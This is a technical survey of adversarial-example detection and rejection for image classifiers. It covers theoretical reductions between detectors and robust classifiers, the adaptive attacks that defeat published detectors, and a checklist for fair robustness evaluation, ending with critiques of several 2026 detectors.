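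Chen and colleagues reduce the penalty for a refusal as the change gets larger, because larger changes are harder to classify correctly. That is a reason to expect less of the classifier, but the person whose image it refuses is no better off. As long as the system accepts smaller changes, neither version penalises it when an attacker uses the whole budget to trigger refusals. If interrupted service is the main concern, a constant penalty for every refusal would be more suitable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could also depend on the input, for example if refusing one road sign were more dangerous than refusing another.

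### When refusal is the right answer

Miller and colleagues argue that in security-critical settings the task is often authentication rather than classification. A system that checks faces or fingerprints should deny access when a sample looks unusual, even if it resembles one authorised person more than any other. Letting in an intruder does far more harm than turning away an authorised person. Rejecting a sample can also reveal less to an attacker trying to reconstruct the classifier from its answers.

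The harm done by a refusal also depends on who submitted the image. If the attacker did, no honest user is waiting for an answer, so refusing even a barely changed image does no harm, though the total robust loss would still penalise it. If attackers intercept an honest user's image, however, a refusal denies service to that user. Miller and colleagues suggest blocking an attacker's access after detection, but in this case that might block the victim instead.

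A high penalty for wrong answers doesn't by itself justify refusing everything, because the system also has honest users. Suppose a refusal has a penalty of 1 and a wrong acceptance has a penalty of 100. The 1,000 attacked images from the first example then give a total penalty of 400 × 100 + 500 = 40,500, while a system that refuses everything gets only 1,000. Now add 100,000 honest requests and a false positive rate of 5%, and ignore mistakes on the honest requests that the system accepts. The first system's total rises by 5,000 to 45,500, while the total for refusing everything rises by 100,000 to 101,000. With only 10,000 honest requests, refusing everything would have the lower total, at 11,000 against 41,000.

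## How much robustness can rejection add in principle and in practice?

In principle, letting a classifier reject inputs doubles the perturbation budget it can withstand. Tramèr proved that a rejecting classifier robust at a budget of ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier robust at ε/2, and vice versa, if computing time is ignored. Measured gains are smaller. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best of the attack-tested systems below was robust on about 57% of images, compared with about 48% for the same networks without a rejection rule.

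### Turning a detector into a classifier

Take a rejecting classifier that is robust on an image x at budget ε. It accepts x with the right label y, and it either refuses every other input within ε of x or labels it y. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never refuses. Given an input x̂, the new classifier follows three steps:

1. If the original system accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it refuses x̂, search every input within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that label.
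3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has changed x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. Any point x′ that the search finds then satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The original system is robust at that distance, so it assigns the label y to x′ if it accepts x′. The search always finds an accepted input, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The new classifier therefore returns y. It is robust at ε/2 on every image where the original system is robust at ε, and it is at least as accurate on untampered images.

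Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, a receiver can correct half as many by choosing the valid message closest to the one that arrived.

The result also implies that if no classifier can do better than a certain error rate at a budget of ε, no rejecting classifier can do better than that rate at 2ε. When the paper applies this to a known trade-off between accuracy and robustness, it gives the rejecting classifier's budget as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.

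### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse starts with a classifier f that gives the right label y to every point within ε/2 of x. The new system rejects an input if f gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it, and otherwise returns f's label. It accepts x because f gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of x.

Suppose that a successful evasion x̂ exists within ε of x, with the wrong label ŷ. The system accepts x̂, so f must label everything within ε/2 of x̂ as ŷ. But the midpoint (x + x̂)/2 is within ε/2 of both images, so f would have to label it both y and ŷ, which is impossible, and therefore no such x̂ can exist.

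Tramèr states both theorems for any metric. The first proof needs only the triangle inequality, but the second needs a midpoint between two inputs, which doesn't exist under some metrics. For example, if pixel values must be whole numbers and the budget is a single brightness step, no image lies halfway between two neighbouring images. With a budget of eight steps, a midpoint exists because the attacker's change to each pixel value can be split into two parts of at most four steps.

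This construction is an instability test that uses exhaustive search. In the flat-boundary model used earlier for the two-sided detector, an attacker has to move the image a distance d₀ to reach the boundary, then a distance *a* beyond it to look stable. Here the system accepts the untampered image only if d₀ is more than ε/2, and *a* is ε/2, so the total distance is more than the attacker's budget of ε.

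The price is paid on untampered images. The system refuses every image that lies within ε/2 of a boundary, even if f labels it correctly, so its accuracy on untampered images falls to f's robust accuracy at ε/2. A smaller refusal radius rejects fewer untampered images but gives less protection. Chen and colleagues generalised the theorem to other radii. For a budget of eight brightness steps, it gives these guarantees:

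| The system refuses if the label changes within | It is robust on correctly labelled images further from the boundary than |
|---|---|
| 0 steps (never refuses) | 8 steps |
| 2 steps | 6 steps |
| 4 steps | 4 steps |
| 6 steps | 6 steps |

Increasing the radius beyond four steps makes the system worse, because it refuses more untampered images. A radius below four can be better when refusing barely changed images is undesirable. With a radius of two, an image more than six steps from the boundary keeps its correct label under any change of up to four steps, and the system refuses it only after larger changes.

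### What "inefficient" means

Neither construction is practical as it stands. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the first has to search every image whose pixel values are all within four steps of the input's. Each of the 3,072 values has up to nine options, which makes up to about 10²⁹³¹ images. PGD can search the same region quickly but may miss the accepted point that the proof relies on.

The constructions use an existing model without additional training data, and need extra computation only when classifying an input. Tramèr therefore thinks a strong detector should be as surprising as a strong classifier, because researchers don't know how to use unlimited computing time to make classifiers more robust. He points to a synthetic problem studied by Schmidt and colleagues, where greater robustness requires more data regardless of the computation available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10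 can also reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, so its poor results on new images don't seem to come from a lack of computing power.

Garg, Bubeck and their colleagues constructed artificial tasks on which robust classification is possible but computationally hard. Such a task could in theory have a practical robust detector but no practical robust classifier, though Tramèr calls these counterexamples unnatural. The reduction therefore can't show that a detector's claimed robustness is impossible, but it does show that the claim, if true, would imply a result about robust classification, which readers can compare with existing results.

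### Checking published claims

If a rejecting classifier is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, then there is a computationally inefficient classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier at 4/255 that Tramèr knew of in 2021, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. When the implied accuracy exceeds the current record at 4/255, the explanation is either a breakthrough in robust classification or a weak attack in the evaluation.

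Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any known. The table shows some of these comparisons, including those for several defences discussed earlier.

| Detector and data | Budget | Claimed robustness with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman's dropout test, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
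| Miller and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Log-odds test, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Two-sided test, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against attacks not designed to evade them. Tramèr treats the results as claims about the worst case, which some designers may not have intended. He also calculates most of the claims from error rates, using the sum described in the previous section.

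The claim for Raghuram's detector on handwritten digits is an even clearer warning sign. Its designers claimed robustness on at least 74% of images with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 1 with a genuine 7. If the system accepts the 7 and labels it correctly, as it should, this counts as a failure on the 1.

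Passing the check is weak evidence that a defence works, because the check can detect an implausibly high claim but not a modest one that is wrong. The log-odds test passed, with a claimed accuracy of 66% against a record of 79%, although logit matching had already reduced its accuracy to zero. The two-sided test failed the check by only two percentage points, although Tramèr and colleagues' binary search had defeated it just as thoroughly.

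### An instability test on a robust classifier

Most of the defeated detectors protected networks that were not robust themselves. For almost every image, such a network mislabels some nearby input, so the converse theorem guarantees almost no robustness for a detector built on it. Chen and colleagues instead applied an instability test to adversarially trained networks.

Chen and colleagues' consistency-based rejection follows the converse construction, with PGD in place of the exhaustive search. It takes the network's label for the input, runs a short attack to change that label, and refuses the input if the attack succeeds. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes ten steps and can change each pixel value by at most 0.0055, or 1.4 brightness levels. They chose this limit so that the system refuses about 5% of the untampered images that the network labels correctly. A limit of four brightness levels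 would give more protection in theory, but the system would refuse far more of these images.

To evade the rule, an attacker needs an input x′ that the network labels wrongly and that keeps its wrong label when the defence attacks it. Let T(x′) be the point where the defence's own attack ends, and let h_j be the probability of class j. For each wrong class j, Chen and colleagues' strongest attack maximises

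log h_j(x′) + log h_j(T(x′)).

Pushing the image deep into the wrong class improves both terms of the attack's objective. This objective would work poorly against the two-sided detector, which rejects images that are too stable, but consistency-based rejection has no upper limit on stability.

The attack needs a gradient for T, so Chen and colleagues use BPDA with the identity function. This approximation suits the defence well because the defence's own attack uses only the signs of its gradients, so T(x′) usually moves by exactly as much as x′ does.

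They ran 200 steps from several starting points with three step sizes, and combined the results with those of two other attacks. For the system built on standard adversarial training, robustness was 60.7% under AutoAttack alone. It fell to 57.5% under an attack that optimised for a confident wrong label without including T, and including T lowered it only slightly further.

The table compares several rejection rules on CIFAR-10, each under attacks that Chen and colleagues adapted to it. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as a failure.

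| System | Untampered images refused | Robustness at 8/255 | Robustness at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Same, refusing low-confidence answers | 13.0% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| Same, with consistency-based rejection | 9.6% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| Rectified confidence (Pang and colleagues) | 12.1% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Extra class for rejection | 2.1% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
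| Stutz's confidence-based defence | 9.1% | 27.7% | 8.8% |

Rejection adds about nine percentage points of robustness at 8/255. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, robustness rose from 48.7% to 57.1%. But the version of standard adversarial training with rejection accepted and correctly labelled only about 80.5% of untampered images, compared with 84.8% labelled correctly without rejection.

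These gains are roughly what the theory predicts. With a refusal radius of 1.4 steps, an attacker with a budget of eight steps has about 6.6 left to cross the boundary. The network's accuracy falls from 84.8% with no attack to 47.6% at eight steps, or about 4.7 points per step, so refusal should add between six and seven points. The measured gain is a little larger. Either curved boundaries or evasions that the attacks missed could explain the difference.

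On handwritten digits the benefit was much greater. Chen and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, then attacked it with changes of up to 0.4. Without rejection, its accuracy fell from 84.7% at 0.3 to zero at 0.4, but with a refusal radius of 0.1, its robustness at 0.4 was 90.4%. The converse theorem predicts this recovery, because an attacker who must end up 0.1 beyond the boundary can use only 0.3 of the 0.4 to reach it.

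A ten- or twenty-step attack can miss label changes that an exhaustive search would find, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to the system as implemented. The evidence for the system's robustness comes from attacks that its designers built in 2023. The claimed robustness of 57% is well below the 79% limit from Tramèr's check, but the log-odds test's claim also passed that check, so passing it doesn't show that a claim is correct.

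The advantage also depends on the attacker wanting a wrong answer rather than a refusal. When refusing any input perturbed within the full budget counts as a failure, robustness at 8/255 is at most 44.4% with standard adversarial training and 45.9% with TRADES, slightly lower than for the same networks without rejection. Checking an input takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the network, plus two ordinary classifications.

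The low scores for Stutz's defence in the table also depend on the choice of attack. The attack its designers proposed left robustness at 43.7% for a budget of 8/255 and 38.2% for 16/255, even with 1,000 steps and ten restarts. Chen and colleagues lowered it much further with 200 steps by targeting each wrong class in turn and seeking a confident prediction for it.

### Pairing two confidence scores

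A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its predicted label. An attacker can raise this probability for a wrong label, so Pang and colleagues also consider the true confidence, which is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y.

If the confidence is above 1/2, the label is correct exactly when the true confidence is also above 1/2. When the label is correct, the two confidences are equal. When it is wrong, the true class is one of the remaining classes, whose confidences sum to less than 1/2, so the true confidence is below 1/2.

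The potential gain from rejection is large. Pang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD, which left its accuracy at 53.6%. They then let it reject up to 5% of the examples it labelled correctly. Accuracy on the accepted inputs was 57.2% when they rejected inputs by confidence and 88.8% when they used true confidence, which is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. But a deployed system can't compute true confidence, because doing so requires the correct label.

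Pang and colleagues therefore train a small additional network to estimate it. This network shares most of its layers with the classifier and outputs a number A(x) between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

confidence × A(x).

The ideal value of A is the true confidence divided by the confidence, so that A times the confidence equals the true confidence. For a correctly labelled input, the ideal value is 1.

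They prove that an imperfect estimate can be good enough. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), the rectified confidence is above 1/2 for every correct label and below 1/2 for every wrong one. For example, if ξ = 0.2, A may be off by 0.1 and the confidence must exceed about 0.56. At a confidence of 0.8, a correct label has an A of at least 0.9, so its rectified confidence is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the label is wrong, the true class has probability at most 0.2, so the ideal value of A is at most 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A is then at most 0.35, and the rectified confidence is at most 0.28.

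The proof applies only to inputs where A is accurate, and an attacker can look for inputs where it isn't. Pang and colleagues estimate that learning A to within ξ = 0.1 is about as hard as sorting images into 20 classes, which they expect to succeed on 70% to 90% of ordinary test images. But they compare keeping A accurate throughout the perturbation budget to training a classifier with certified robustness. In Tramèr's survey, such classifiers had certified robustness on about a third of CIFAR-10 images for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

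In practice, rectified confidence improved little on ordinary confidence. Under 100 steps of PGD that targeted only the classifier, it raised accuracy on accepted inputs from 57.3% to 58.2% with standard adversarial training, and from 57.6% to 58.5% with TRADES. Under Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks, it did slightly worse than ordinary confidence at 8/255 (48.8% against 50.0%) and slightly better at 16/255. Its main advantage is that it adds very little computation.

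### Learning when to refuse

Another approach is to train the classifier and the rejection rule together on adversarial examples. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) does this for two-class problems. It trains a classifier f and a rejection function r, and rejects an input when r is zero or less. The loss is 1 for an accepted wrong answer, c for a rejection, and 0 for an accepted correct answer. During training, PGD searches within the budget for the input with the highest loss, and the system learns to reduce that loss.

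The penalty c for rejecting an input has to lie between 0 and 1/2. If c were 0, the system could reject every input without penalty, and if it were 1/2 or more, guessing between two classes would on average be penalised no more than rejecting. These penalties jump between values and have no useful gradient, so Kato and colleagues replace them with a function that bounds them from above. They prove a bound on how much worse the system can do on new data than on its training data, but only for linear models.

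Their experiments with linear models also compare rejection with ordinary adversarial training. On the small "australian" data set, an attack of size 0.01 produced an error of 23.7% with adversarial training alone. Adding rejection with c = 0.2 reduced the error to 13.1%, while the system refused 15.1% of inputs. An attack ten times larger defeated the rejection function as well as the classifier, so the system refused no inputs and the error was 55.3% with or without rejection.

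The results for neural networks are harder to interpret. Kato and colleagues trained networks to distinguish aeroplanes from the other CIFAR-10 classes. At an attack budget of 8/255, their method had an error of 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for a network that could reject inputs but had no adversarial training. Their method rejected only 3.8% of inputs, so adversarial training probably accounts for most of the improvement. If the test set kept CIFAR-10's usual proportions, both error rates are also worse than that of a system that always answers "not an aeroplane", which would be wrong only 10% of the time under any attack.

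Pang and colleagues later adapted the method to all ten CIFAR-10 classes and tuned its settings. Under 100 steps of PGD, its accuracy on accepted inputs was 36.0%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold. Three other methods that train a rejection rule with the classifier, or derive one from its outputs, also scored lower than the confidence threshold in the same test, between 51.7% and 57.0%.

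### Refusing with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a particular image. The usual method is to calculate limits on how much the classifier's outputs can change when the input changes by a given amount. If the chosen class has the highest score everywhere within those limits, the label can't change.

Such a certificate makes the converse construction practical. The system tries to certify that the label is constant within ε/2 of the input, and refuses the input if it can't. If the system accepts an image and labels it correctly, no evasion exists for that image, because by the midpoint argument a successful evasion would need a certificate that contradicts the one for the original image. But the calculated limits are often loose, so the system may refuse an image even when its label is constant within that distance.

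Tramèr compares a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the classifier is provably robust on 39% of images at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The detector reaches 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. At twice the budget, the detector comes within two points of the classifier, almost exactly as the factor of two predicts. At the same budget of 8/255, it is only four points ahead.

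These percentages are lower than the 57% for consistency-based rejection, but a better attack could reduce that figure. These are certified, so no attack can lower them if they were calculated correctly. When Chen and colleagues trained a version of Sheikholeslami's system with PGD in place of the certified limits, it lost the guarantee and was no more robust than a classifier given ordinary adversarial training.

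Randomized smoothing provides certificates for ℓ2 changes without examining the network's interior. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the label that the network chooses most often. If the network gives the same label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then the majority label stays the same for every change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

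For a flat boundary, this reverses the flip calculation from the noise tests, with R as the distance to the boundary. The formula also holds for other shapes, because a flat boundary is the one where the smallest change can overturn the majority.

A rejection rule can accept an input only when R exceeds ε/2. With σ = 0.25 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, more than 84% of noisy copies must then agree. If the system accepts both the original image and an altered version within the budget, their midpoint must have the same majority label as both, so their labels match. An attacker can still create stable wrong answers, as OptMargin did, but only from images that the system would have rejected or mislabelled without the attack.

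The rule resembles an ordinary noise test, but its guarantee depends on returning the majority label and on refusing even untampered images when the majority is too small. The network also has to recognise images under heavy noise, which usually requires training on noisy images.

A system can't test every noisy copy, so it has to estimate p from a sample. If 50 copies all get the same label, p is above 87% with 99.9% confidence, which is enough in this example. But an image with a true p of 90% would produce 50 matching labels only 0.5% of the time, so the system needs many more copies to avoid refusing it. The 0.1% chance of error applies to each submission. If the system draws fresh noise every time and lets an attacker submit an image 1,000 times, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance can be as high as 63%.

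## What must a fair adaptive evaluation include, and do recent papers include it?

Unless a defence comes with a certificate, the evidence for its robustness is that attacks on it failed. An evaluation is fair if those attacks were about as strong as a determined, well-informed attacker's would be. The defeats described so far suggest what a fair evaluation requires and in what order to do it. The evaluations of four detectors published in 2026 meet some of these requirements. The designers all included the rejection rule in the attack's objective, which many earlier evaluations left out, but they say much less about how they balanced that objective or checked that the attack worked.

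### An order of work

1. State the threat model and fix the threshold. The threat model gives the perturbation budget and its norm, what the attacker knows, how often they may submit an input, and whether a refusal counts as a win for them. Without it, two people can attack the same defence and disagree about whether it held. The tester then sets the threshold on untampered images, before any attack, because the attacker will aim at whatever threshold is in place.

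2. Attack the classifier alone, then the rejection rule alone. For the rule, start from inputs that it refuses and look for nearby ones that it accepts, whatever their label. If this succeeds on only 30% of images, an attack on both parts is unlikely to do better, and the tester should first find out why.

3. Attack both together with several objectives, and tune the weights. No single objective has worked on every defence. The tester can try a weighted sum, alternating steps, matched logits, larger margins for the wrong class and a separate attack for each wrong class. For a weighted sum, seven runs cover values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 in tenfold steps. As λ rises, the attack should fool the classifier less often and pass the rule more often. If the best value is at one end of the range, the range was too narrow.

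4. Account for randomness. The attack should average its gradients over the defence's random choices, and the score should allow for repeated submissions, because an image that the rule usually refuses may pass on a later try. A defender can stop identical submissions from helping by deriving the noise from the image itself. But changing one pixel by one brightness step then gives the attacker a new draw.

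5. Add an attack that uses no gradients. It needs only the system's final answer and treats a refusal as a failure, so a rule that blocks gradients can't mislead it. These attacks are slow, but a small sample of images is enough for a comparison. If the gradient-free attack does better than the gradient attack, the gradient attack is faulty.

6. Increase the budget and the number of steps. Success should rise with both, and should reach 100% when there is no budget. If it stops rising well below that, the search is probably stuck.

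7. Test the attack itself, using the binarization test and the failure indicators. An attack can get through the first six steps and still miss adversarial examples that exist.

8. Release the code and the adversarial examples. Released code lets others find faults such as the missing sign in the two-sided detector's PGD. With the examples themselves, anyone can check within minutes whether each one is within the budget, mislabelled and accepted.

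Following the steps in this order saves work, because a fault in an early step usually invalidates the later ones. In the final score, an image should count as a failure for the defence if any of the attacks succeeded on it.

### Falcon's constructive noise

*Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a detector called Falcon. It is meant for a third party that screens images on their way to a commercial recognition service and sees only the labels and confidence scores that the service returns. Like the noise tests described earlier, Falcon disturbs the image and checks whether the output changes, but it computes a disturbance for each image instead of drawing one at random.

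Shen and colleagues start from what they call the tolerance gap, the difference between the noise intensity needed to change the classifier's label for an image and the intensity needed for its adversarial version. In their example, a photograph of a soccer ball kept its label up to an intensity of about 2.4, while the label of the adversarial version changed at 0.1. Any noise with an intensity inside the gap separates the two images, because it changes only the adversarial version's label. Gaussian noise often fails to separate them because it disturbs the whole picture, including the parts the classifier relies on. For some images the gap for Gaussian noise was negative, meaning that the original's label changed at a lower intensity than the adversarial version's.

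Falcon therefore tries to keep the noise away from the important parts of the picture. One network compresses the image and another reconstructs it. The reconstruction keeps the main shapes and loses fine detail, and the difference between the image and its reconstruction, n, becomes the noise. In a tampered image, n should also contain part of the attacker's change. A third network chooses the intensity σ, and Falcon sends both x and x + σn to the service. Its instability statistic is

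s(x) = Flag + 1 − cos(F(x), F(x + σn)),

where F gives the list of confidence scores. Flag is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional. If the scores go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the statistic is about 0.11. If they go to 0.4 and 0.6, the label changes and the statistic is about 1.36.

The third network learns to choose σ by minimising

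1/σ + 0.1 · ‖σn‖.

The first term favours strong noise, which disturbs tampered images more. The second limits the noise so that untampered images keep their labels. All three networks train only on untampered images, so Falcon doesn't depend on examples from a particular attack.

Falcon caught 85% to 94% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 89% to 94% on ImageNet, at a false positive rate of 5%, when tested against ten attacks that ignored the detector. Shen and colleagues also used 100 photographs to test it on six commercial services, including Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's. It caught 78% to 96% of adversarial examples there, using two queries per image. A vote over about 1,000 noisy copies of each image caught 59% to 76%, with false positive rates of 11% to 15%.

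Falcon's detection rate depends heavily on its training images. A version trained on CIFAR-10 caught 6% of adversarial examples made from photographs of faces, and one trained on ImageNet caught 34%. A third party that doesn't know which images its customers will send could therefore get much lower detection rates than those above.

Shen and colleagues also prove that the tolerance gap is usually positive under two conditions. The adversarial image must usually lie closer to the decision boundary than the original, and the noise must push adversarial images towards the boundary more than it pushes original ones. They checked the first condition on examples made with AutoAttack, and it held for 96% of CIFAR-10 images and 95% of ImageNet images. But they did not adapt AutoAttack to Falcon. They estimated the distances with a method from He, Li and Song, whose OptMargin attack is designed to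 move images away from the boundary. The theorem therefore covers attacks that stop near the boundary, but an adaptive attacker has no reason to stop there.

### How Falcon fared against attackers who knew about it

Shen and colleagues tested three kinds of adaptive attack. The first changes only the image regions that matter most to the classifier, because Falcon's noise largely avoids them. The second adds terms for the detector to the attack's loss. The third uses the orthogonal and selective steps of Bryniarski and colleagues. The table gives Falcon's detection rates for the PGD versions of these attacks, with a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. The last column gives the rates when Falcon was trained on images from only ten of the classifier's 1,000 classes.

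| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Faces | ImageNet, ten training classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 92.9% | 93.1% | 92.5% | 82.3% |
| Important regions only | 90.5% | 92.5% | 90.1% | 81.1% |
| Detector terms in the loss | 66.5% | 60.5% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Orthogonal or selective steps | 68.8% | 64.0% | 62.5% | 51.9% |

The attack on important regions hardly lowers detection, but it isn't optimised against the rejection rule. When attacks do target the rule, about two in five adversarial ImageNet images go undetected. Shen and colleagues say the detection rate is above 64% when Falcon's training images match the classifier's, although their results include rates as low as 60.5%. In the same test, Falcon did far better than feature squeezing, an older defence that caught almost none of the examples made with orthogonal or selective steps.

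The threat model is clear, but the threshold is not. The method sets it at 0.5, while the results are for a false positive rate of exactly 5%, which normally requires a threshold chosen to give that rate. The paper also reports that rejecting images only when their label changed gave a false positive rate of 5.28% on ImageNet and caught 87.3% of the examples from one attack. The statistic is above 1 if and only if the label changes, so lowering the false positive rate to 5% would require a threshold above 1, and Falcon could then catch at most 87.3%. Yet the reported detection rate for the full statistic is 90.0%, so the two results can't come from the same images and the same noise.

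Shen and colleagues report how often the unaware attacks fooled the classifier, but not how often the adaptive ones did. Loss terms that help an image pass the detector can also pull it back towards its correct label. If the adaptive attack still fools the classifier on 95% of images and Falcon catches 60.5% of those, 37.5% of attacks succeed. If it fools the classifier on only half, about 20% succeed, and the attack is probably badly balanced. They also report no attack on the detector alone, which would show how well the search can lower the statistic when it doesn't also have to fool the classifier.

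### The loss that attacked Falcon

The attack with detector terms uses the loss

L = L_classifier + W(n, δ) + σ + CE(F(x′), F(x′ + σn)),

where δ is the attacker's change and CE is the cross-entropy between the outputs without and with Falcon's noise. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how different two distributions are, here those of Falcon's noise and the attacker's change. All three detector terms have a weight of 1, and Shen and colleagues report no search for better weights.

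The signs in the loss are a more serious problem. The attacker wants Falcon's noise to miss the attacker's change, so W should get larger, while σ and the cross-entropy should get smaller. The printed loss adds the three terms, so at least one of them works against the attack whether the attack raises or lowers the total. The released code may use different signs, so this needs checking before anyone relies on it.

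Lowering σ may not help the attacker either. The loss that trains Falcon's third network is smallest at

σ = √(10/‖n‖),

which makes the total length of the noise, σ‖n‖, equal to √(10‖n‖). To halve σ, an attacker would have to make n four times as long, and the total noise would then double. A real network only approximates this minimum, so an attacker might find images for which it chooses a low σ by mistake. Even so, σ alone is a poor measure of how much noise Falcon adds.

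The cross-entropy term comes closest to what Falcon measures. It is low when the classifier is confident of the same class with and without the noise, and such an image passes the detector. A simpler attack would keep only this term and the classifier's loss, and tune the weight between them. Shen and colleagues warn that a very complex loss can make the attack less effective. Another simple test would raise the margin in Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Shen and colleagues set to 1 in their non-adaptive tests. Falcon has no upper limit on stability, so it wouldn't reject an image for lying deep inside the wrong class.

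The orthogonal and selective steps avoid the weighting problem, and their detection rates were within about four percentage points of those for the weighted loss. This is some evidence that the weights alone don't explain Falcon's results. But the paper doesn't state which detector loss those steps used, and if they used the same three terms, they have the same problem with signs.

Two of the remaining steps are straightforward. Falcon uses the same noise every time for a given image, so an attacker has no randomness to average over and gains nothing by submitting the image twice. Shen and colleagues have also released their code and data.

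The Falcon paper includes an adaptive attack that uses queries and substitute networks instead of the classifier's own gradients. Falcon caught 82.4% of this attack's examples on ImageNet. However, the attack could make only 200 queries, whereas HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the final label, could make up to 100,000 in the non-adaptive tests. A tester could adapt HopSkipJump to Falcon just by counting every refusal as a failed attempt, but the paper includes no such test.

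### A budget nine times larger

When Shen and colleagues increased the budget, the attack with detector terms gained very little:

| Budget | AUC |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.914 |
| 16/255 | 0.902 |
| 25/255 | 0.900 |
| 75/255 | 0.875 |

They take this as evidence of robustness. But a change of 75 brightness steps per pixel value is large enough to transform a picture, so a good attack should find many more evasions at that size. A nearly constant AUC is a warning sign that the attack's search is failing.

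Tramèr's check on published claims supports the same conclusion. Suppose that Falcon's detection rate on ImageNet stays near 60% at 75/255. Subtracting the false positives (5%), the missed examples (40%) and the classifier's ordinary errors (21%) from 100% leaves a claimed robustness of at least 34%. By Tramèr's theorem, an ordinary classifier could then reach 34% at about half that budget, 37/255, if computing time didn't matter, whereas the best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's survey reached 5% at 13/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, the check gives no reason for doubt. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 56%, below the 79% that the best classifier reached at half that budget.

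The attack settings may be part of the explanation. In the non-adaptive tests, PGD took 40 steps of size 0.03, and the whole budget was 8/255, or about 0.031. If the adaptive attack used the same step size, a single step could move a pixel from its original value almost to the edge of its allowed range, which is too coarse for a search that has to stop where two conditions both hold.

Shen and colleagues report neither a binarization test nor any of the failure indicators, so Falcon's true detection rate against a good adaptive attack could be well below 60%. Showing that Falcon is broken would still require an attack that evades it more often.

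### Three other detectors from 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The system rejects an input when the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. They train the verifier on attacks that target both networks at once. Some of these attacks also imitate the classifier's internal activations for the target class, which they call its signature.

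*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for models that relate images to text. These models turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The defence compares an image's embedding with those of randomly chosen untampered images and treats unusual distances as suspicious.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests inputs in batches rather than one at a time, checking whether a batch as a whole differs from a set of untampered images. It measures how widely the images' internal features are spread and, as an instability statistic, how those features vary when Gaussian noise disturbs each image.

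The table shows how the evaluations of all four detectors handle three of the requirements.

| Detector | Is rejection in the objective? | Is its weight tuned? | Is the attack itself tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Yes, through three added terms | No search reported; all weights are 1 | No binarization test or indicators |
| Signature-guided verifier | Yes, jointly with the classifier | No search reported; weight of 1 in the training attack | No binarization test or indicators, but a check of each example's label and size |
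| GeoDetect | Yes, through the detector's score | One weight, 0.1, in the main results | Not in the main text |
| USAD | Yes, through the test statistic | Not discussed in the main text | Not in the main text |

The verifier's results are the easiest to interpret, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept only examples that fooled the classifier and counted how many the verifier accepted. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it accepted 57% of them. The attacks fooled the classifier at least 96% of the time, so they got past both the classifier and the verifier on at least about 55% of images. The system is therefore robust on at most about 45% of the images that the classifier gets right. Each attack aimed at a single wrong class, and an attacker who could try all nine would do at least as well.

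Three ℓ∞ attacks gave nearly the same result on the verifier, which suggests that their search methods weren't the main limit. But they all aimed to fool the classifier and pass the verifier together, so their agreement can't show whether a different objective would do better. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report as a limitation that an ℓ2 attack with changes of length up to 3.0 got past the verifier 96% of the time. They also report that their signatures made the verifier easier to evade, since it accepted 57% of the ℓ∞ examples with them and 51% without. Most of the protection came from training on attacks that target both networks. In a separate comparison, leaving out that training raised the acceptance rate from 54% to 99.8%.

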